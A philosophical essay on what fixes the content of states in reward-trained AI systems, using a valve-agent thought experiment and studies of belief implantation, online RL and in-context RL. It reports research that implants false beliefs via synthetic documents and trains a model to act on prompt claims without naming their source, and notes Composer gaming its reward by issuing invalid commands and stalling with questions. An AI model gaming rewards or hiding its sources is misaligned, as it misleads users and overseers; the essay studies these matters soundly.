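### Retraining the valve agent

Suppose the engineers trained the valve agent in January to drain full tanks, and froze θ at 0.88 on 1 February. By summer the owners worry less about overflows than about high pressure bursting the pipe that supplies the tank. Opening the drain relieves some of the strain on the pipe. So on 1 June the engineers start training the agent again, using a program that reads a pressure gauge on the pipe. The program gives a reward of 1 for opening the drain when the pressure is high or shutting it when the pressure is low, and 0 otherwise. High pressure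 pushes more water into the tank, so "high pressure" and "full tank" are both true or both false in 80% of cases.

The agent still has its old sensor. Of every 100 times that U comes on, the tank is full 90 times. If pressure agrees with the water level equally often whether or not the tank is full, the pressure is high on 72 of those 90 times and on 2 of the other 10. Opening the drain when U is on therefore earns reward 74 times in 100, down from 90. Since this is still more than half the time, the average change in θ per trial is still positive, though smaller than in January. As a result of the retraining, the agent opens the drain in response to U more often in July than it did in May.

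Suppose U comes on 100 times a day. The date on which U comes to mean "high pressure" depends on which facts fix its content:

| What fixes the content of U | When U comes to mean "high pressure" |
|---|---|
| Original history: the rewards that first established the response | Never |
| Recent history: the rewards in the last 1,000 trials | 6 June if most of these trials must come from the new program, the end of 10 June if all of them must |
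| Present disposition: what the agent now tends to do | Never |

The case for the original history is that January's rewards explain why the agent opens the drain at all. But with a learning rate of 0.01, θ would on average double to 1.76 after about 1,130 trials, on 12 June. After that, the pressure program has contributed more to the weight than the water program did. If content depends on which rewards contributed most over the whole history, "12 June" is a better answer than "never" to the question of when the content changes.

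The recent-history view applies Peter Godfrey-Smith's account of biological functions, in which recent selection determines what a trait is for. The dates it gives are partly arbitrary, because nothing about the agent makes 1,000 trials the right number. From 1 to 10 June, those trials include rewards from both programs, so U has no settled truth value when the tank and the pressure disagree.

We also have to measure recency in trials rather than days. If "recent" meant the last ten days, U would have lost its function by 11 February, because the frozen agent no longer received rewards. Counting trials avoids this, because January's trials remain the latest ones until June. But if we counted only the generations in which selection favoured flight, the same method would let an emu's wings keep the function of flying. We could reply that U still opens the drain, whereas the emu's wings no longer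 lift anything, but this makes function depend partly on present performance.

On the present-tendency version of the dispositional reading, the retraining gives us no reason to reinterpret U, because U still causes the same action and still matches a full tank more often than high pressure. On the resumed-training version, U would instead change its meaning on 1 June, because the engineers connect the new program that day, even though the program has not yet given any rewards.

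Suppose the engineers freeze the agent again on 1 July. Two days later the tank is full, the pressure is low, and the drain opens because U is on. U is true if the original history fixes its content, but false if the recent history does. The best argument for using past reward to fix content was that it explains what the agent does now. By July both programs help explain that, so the argument supports a mixed or unsettled content better than it supports either answer.

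The result also depends on where the engineers put the gauge. Pressure at the bottom of the tank is high because the tank is full. If the gauge were there, the water level would be the nearest common cause of U and the reward, and U would still mean "full". So a new reward program need not change content if it only measures the same condition with a different instrument.

### Slow switching

Philosophers have discussed a similar change of meaning in people. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and taps contain XYZ, a substance that looks and tastes like water but is not H2O. Suppose someone moves there overnight without knowing it, points at a lake and says "That's water". At first this is false, because their word still refers to H2O. After they have spent years drinking XYZ and talking to the neighbours, the word plausibly refers to XYZ,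 which would make the same sentence true. The traveller never notices the change, and it makes little sense to ask which day it happened. Tyler Burge discussed cases of this kind in 1988, and philosophers call them "slow switching".

This makes the vague dates for the valve agent less worrying. Supporters of teleosemantics also tend to agree with Putnam and Burge that two physically identical beings can refer to different things, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

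But the traveller's surroundings change, whereas the valve agent stays with the same tank and only the reward changes. If "water" comes to refer to XYZ because XYZ now causes people to use the word, the comparison doesn't support the interpretation that U represents pressure, because the same water still turns U on.

The traveller also keeps learning, but a frozen agent sold to the fire station is more like a traveller who can't form new habits or memories. On the historical reading, its U would keep its old meaning even after twenty years, so a slow switch would never happen.

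Memory causes a further difficulty. The traveller may remember swimming in water as a child, see a lake on Twin Earth and conclude that they have swum in that kind of liquid before. Paul Boghossian used cases like this to argue that, if meaning depends on our surroundings, we can reason invalidly without being able to tell by reflection. The valve agent could have a similar problem if it counted how often U came on and called an inspector at 1,000. Some of the count would record full tanks and some high pressure, and nothing in the agent would distinguish them.

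### Reward that changes nothing

The valve agent's learning rule multiplies each update by the reward. Many algorithms instead use the difference between the reward and what the system expected, as in the error that Butlin describes for Q-learning. For the valve agent, the rule would become

θ ← θ + α · (r − b) · ∇log π(a)

where b is the expected reward. Suppose α is 1, splashes no longer occur, the original water program is running, and the agent opens the drain on 99% of the occasions when U is on. It then expects a reward of 0.99.

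| When U is on | Change in θ under the original rule | Change in θ with expected reward subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the drain (99% of trials) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The agent shuts the drain (1% of trials) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Average per trial | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

The average is the same, but under the new rule almost all of it comes from the rare mistakes. If the agent always takes the action it prefers, it opens the drain every time, earns exactly what it expects and never changes again, even though the program keeps producing 1s.

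Developers often train language models with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer is "Warsaw" and earns a reward of 1, the reward has no effect on the weights.

Such a reward might maintain the function of U in the agent that opens the drain 99% of the time, because training corrects its occasional lapses. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that biological selection can continue after every animal has a trait, because it still removes harmful mutations as they arise. This reasoning doesn't extend to the agent that always opens the drain, which has no lapses for training to correct.

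We can apply the definition in Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), where a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. "Differential" means that the trait did better than some alternative. Garson's example is a kitten with one eye covered from birth. Over the next few months, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye. If experimenters cover both eyes, the neurons continue to respond to both, so disuse alone can't explain the loss. The connections from the open eye displace those from the covered eye, and according to Garson, whatever activity let them do so becomes their function.

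Opening and shutting compete in a similar way in the valve agent. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so one can become more likely only if the other becomes less likely. January's rewards could therefore give the response to U a function, but the later rewards that change nothing could not give it a new one, because they don't favour opening over anything. Under Hebb's rule, neurons that are often active together become more strongly connected. Garson similarly holds that, without competition, this can at most amplify an existing function. Hardness isn't a function of the rocks on a beach for a similar reason. Hard rocks outlast soft ones, but one rock's survival normally makes no difference to another's.

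In the pressure example, if pressure had matched fullness every time and the agent had already been opening the drain every time, the new program would have changed nothing. So on Garson's definition, U could not have come to mean "high pressure", no matter how many rewards the agent received.

Under Garson's definition, a function that selection has established doesn't need further rewards to persist. The recent-history view does require something like continued reward. It oddly implies that after 1,000 trials without an update, the perfect agent's U would lose its function, while the U of an agent that still made occasional mistakes would keep its function.

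The same problem arises in biology for traits that have stopped varying. Schwartz's solution, in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, is that a trait keeps its function as long as it continues to be useful. On this view, the perfect agent's U would keep its function, because opening the drain still earns 1. A simpler solution is to count only the trials that changed θ, so that the last rewards that changed it continue to fix the content.

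The perfect agent also weakens the case for premise 4, that whatever plays the role of desire must be present when the belief causes the action. Whyte's reinforcement clause, read literally, is false of this agent, since no reward makes it more likely to open the drain. Yet it would be strange if U lost its truth condition in the middle of training because the agent had stopped making mistakes. A lapse would bring a correction, but appealing to this makes content depend on corrections that never happen, and the frozen agent behaves in exactly the same way without them.

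### Beliefs implanted by documents

Training without reward can change what a model appears to believe. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give language models false beliefs by training them to predict text. One falsehood was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Given a description of a world where this was true, a language model wrote news articles, textbook passages and other documents that took it for granted. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this separately for 24 falsehoods and compared the results with putting the falsehood in a prompt and with editing the weights directly.

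Tests of how far the model would use the falsehood included requests for smart oven code and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and training on documents both worked well on these tasks, while direct editing did badly. When a second model argued against the falsehood for four turns, models that had it only from a prompt often gave it up, while models trained on documents usually defended it.

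The documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues also looked inside a smaller model, in which they had implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and tested them on subjects left out of the probes' training. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed three of the five about events before the model's original training data ended and all of those about later events. A probe that detects a falsehood may also be responding to something other than disbelief, such as the unusual wording of the documents.

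The document training never rewarded the model for a successful action. If a state could get its content only from rewards that followed that same state, the model would have no belief about baking temperatures. That is hard to accept when the model writes 450°F into an oven's program and defends the figure in an argument.

The historical reading need not lead to this conclusion. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct had learned from human feedback before Slocum and colleagues trained it on their documents. That feedback may have shaped a general mechanism for using stored information to answer questions, and the documents may have changed only the information. If so, the model's state would mean that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, and it would be false, just as the float could give a false reading at a depth that never occurred in training.

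Moving the valve agent's sensor halfway down the tank would have a similar effect. U would come on in half-empty tanks, so it would be false more often, but it would still mean "full". By contrast, the pressure program left the sensor alone and changed what opening the drain had to match. So training can change what a model believes without changing what its states mean, and the documents seem to have done this. If they had changed what the model meant by "°F", we would expect strange answers about fevers and freezing points too.

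The recent-history view has more trouble here than it had with pressure. The most recent training favoured the figure 450 because the documents contained it, regardless of how real ovens behave. If this training fixed the content, the state might mean only that certain documents give 450°F, which is true. A defender of the view could look instead to the training that last shaped the mechanism for answering questions. But document training can change weights throughout the network, so we can't assume that it left this mechanism unchanged.

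A better test would start with a model that had never been trained with reward. Researchers could train it on the documents, then teach it to answer questions by imitation alone. If it kept answering 450°F just as consistently when challenged, that would be good evidence that a state can function as a belief without reward.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any statement placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim placed before each document, and tested it on claims that were not in its training data. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the share of answers showing belief rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65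 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. The model was easier to argue out of a claim than models trained on documents about that claim alone.

The next stage trained the model with GRPO. The model received a reward of 1 if it acted as though the claim were true and never named the prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. This made it mention the prompt less often, and on some tests it did about as well as models trained on a single claim.

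The claims at this stage were false, and acting on a claim earned reward because it was in the prompt. Under the historical formula, the condition behind the reward was therefore that the prompt contained the claim, so the model may have a true belief about its prompt and a habit of not mentioning it.

Sutradhar and Roger trained the model on their own measure of belief, and warn that a high score may therefore no longer show that it believes the claim. So they also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a network's middle layers into words. When the original model processed a false claim in the prompt, the lens often produced words like "false" and "mistaken". For the trained models, it produced them about as rarely as for true claims. This is evidence against the models inwardly rejecting the claim. But it doesn't show whether their state is about cakes or about what the prompt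 says about cakes, because neither would make the word "mistaken" likely.

### Models that keep learning

Some deployed systems do go on receiving reward. Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is a, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

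0.75a − 0.25(1 − a) = a − 0.25

so a suggestion is worth making when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model trained in this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted 28% more of those it made, in relative terms.

The same company updates Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands, as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the engineers turn users' responses into rewards, adjust the weights and test the new version before releasing it.

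Whyte's reinforcement clause is literally true again here, because when a programmer accepts one of Composer's suggestions, similar suggestions become more likely. Premise 3, that the model receives no reward, is therefore false. Each released version is frozen for a few hours, and the rewards it earns change its successor. But we would say that the hungry person who took the drug still wanted food before it wore off, and it seems just as reasonable to treat successive versions of Composer as one system that learns.

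*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains that deployed language models seldom receive a numerical reward. They usually receive text, such as an error message or a description of what happened. The paper proposes a cycle in which developers collect a model's experience in use, train the lessons into its weights and deploy it again.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the messages people send after an answer. If a user complains, the method compares the original answer with what the model would have said had it known about the complaint, and uses the comparison to train the model. Whyte's clause could also hold of such a system, because it concerns how likely a behaviour is and doesn't mention numbers. But the model has to understand the complaint to learn the right thing from it. The standard of success then depends partly on what the model's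 states already mean, so it can't fully explain their content.

Continual learning also creates a new problem, because the reward may keep changing. Behdin and colleagues list "evolving goals" among their reasons for letting deployed systems learn, since regulations and the priorities of the people in charge can change. Composer's engineers changed its reward in response to the model's own behaviour. They originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so it learned to avoid a negative reward by issuing invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. The engineers then began counting these commands as failures. They also had to change the reward after Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions.

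Cursor Tab's simplified reward illustrates how further training can change the content of an internal state. Suppose a state causes the model to show a suggestion. Under the reward values above, this state plausibly means that the chance of acceptance is over 25%. If the engineers changed the values to 0.5 for acceptance and −0.5 for rejection, a suggestion would be worth making only when that chance was over 50%. After enough training on the new values, the state would presumably come to mean that the chance is over 50%.

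If the reward changes often enough, no such meaning can form. Suppose the valve agent's program switched between water and pressure every five days. After ten days, the last 1,000 trials would always include 500 of each, and on the recent-history view U would never have a definite truth value when water and pressure disagreed. The original history would give U a stable content, but after years of updates it might explain very little of what the agent does.

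The reward can also change in effect while its formula stays the same. Behdin and colleagues point out that a recommender system may change what its users like. If programmers began to accept Tab's suggestions out of habit, acceptance would be weaker evidence that the code was right, and the condition behind the reward would have changed without any decision by the engineers.

A change of reward doesn't always threaten content. Suppose Composer has a state that registers when a task is likely to fail. Under the old reward, this state led Composer to issue a broken command. Under the new one, it should lead to something else, such as a more careful attempt. The best action under both rewards depends on whether the task is likely to fail, so the state could keep that content while its effects change.

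Whyte separated the milk in the fridge from its freshness in a similar way, and retraining allows the same kind of comparison for the valve agent. Suppose the engineers first train it to open the drain of a full tank, and the fire station then trains it to shut the drain of a full tank. Fullness determines the right action in both cases, so U can mean "full" throughout. Under the pressure program, a different condition determines the right action. Changing the reward can therefore make a state's content clearer if the same condition matters under every reward.

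### When a frozen model reads its rewards

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, built a system that learns from reward while its weights stay fixed. They first trained ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on many separate tasks and recorded every observation, action and reward. They then trained a network to predict the next action from a stretch of this record long enough to show the algorithm improving. On a new task, the trained network read the record of its own actions and rewards, and did better as the record grew.

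In one task, the network had 100 tries at choosing among ten options. The rewards were mostly under odd-numbered options during training and even-numbered ones in the test. The network adapted to this reversal better than an existing system designed to learn within a session. A similar network trained only on the records of experts did poorly on both the reversed tasks and tasks like those it was trained on.

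In this system, the reinforcement clause can be literally true of a frozen model. If the fourth option gives a reward of 1, the network becomes more likely to choose it again, even though its weights don't change. When the session ends and the operator clears the record, the network loses what it learned. It is more natural to say that the network wants 1s throughout and changes its beliefs about which option gives them, so we don't have to say that any state changed its meaning during the session.

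Even here, the network's training explains why it pursues 1s. Laskin and colleagues trained it by imitation, so no reward ever adjusted its weights. It repeats what earned 1 because the learners in the records did so, and it would have learned to pursue 0s if they had. We can tell which number it pursues from its present behaviour, without knowing this history, so it suits the dispositional reading much better than the valve agent does. But it pursues the number and has no preference of its own about the water in a tank, so it would learn equally well from the engineers or the fire station, as long as they wrote 1 beside the action they wanted.

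Ordinary language models may not use rewards in this way, even when their prompts include them. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (also titled *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*), Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores cause the improvement in a model's answers in experiments like those of Song and colleagues. Using six models and four benchmarks, they reversed the scores, replaced them with random ones or removed them. The answers improved by almost the same amount in every case, even when the instructions told the models to reason about the rewards. If high and low scores have nearly the same effect on what a model does next, the scores are hardly reinforcing anything. The reinforcement clause then gives us no more reason to attribute a desire to this model than to the frozen valve agent.
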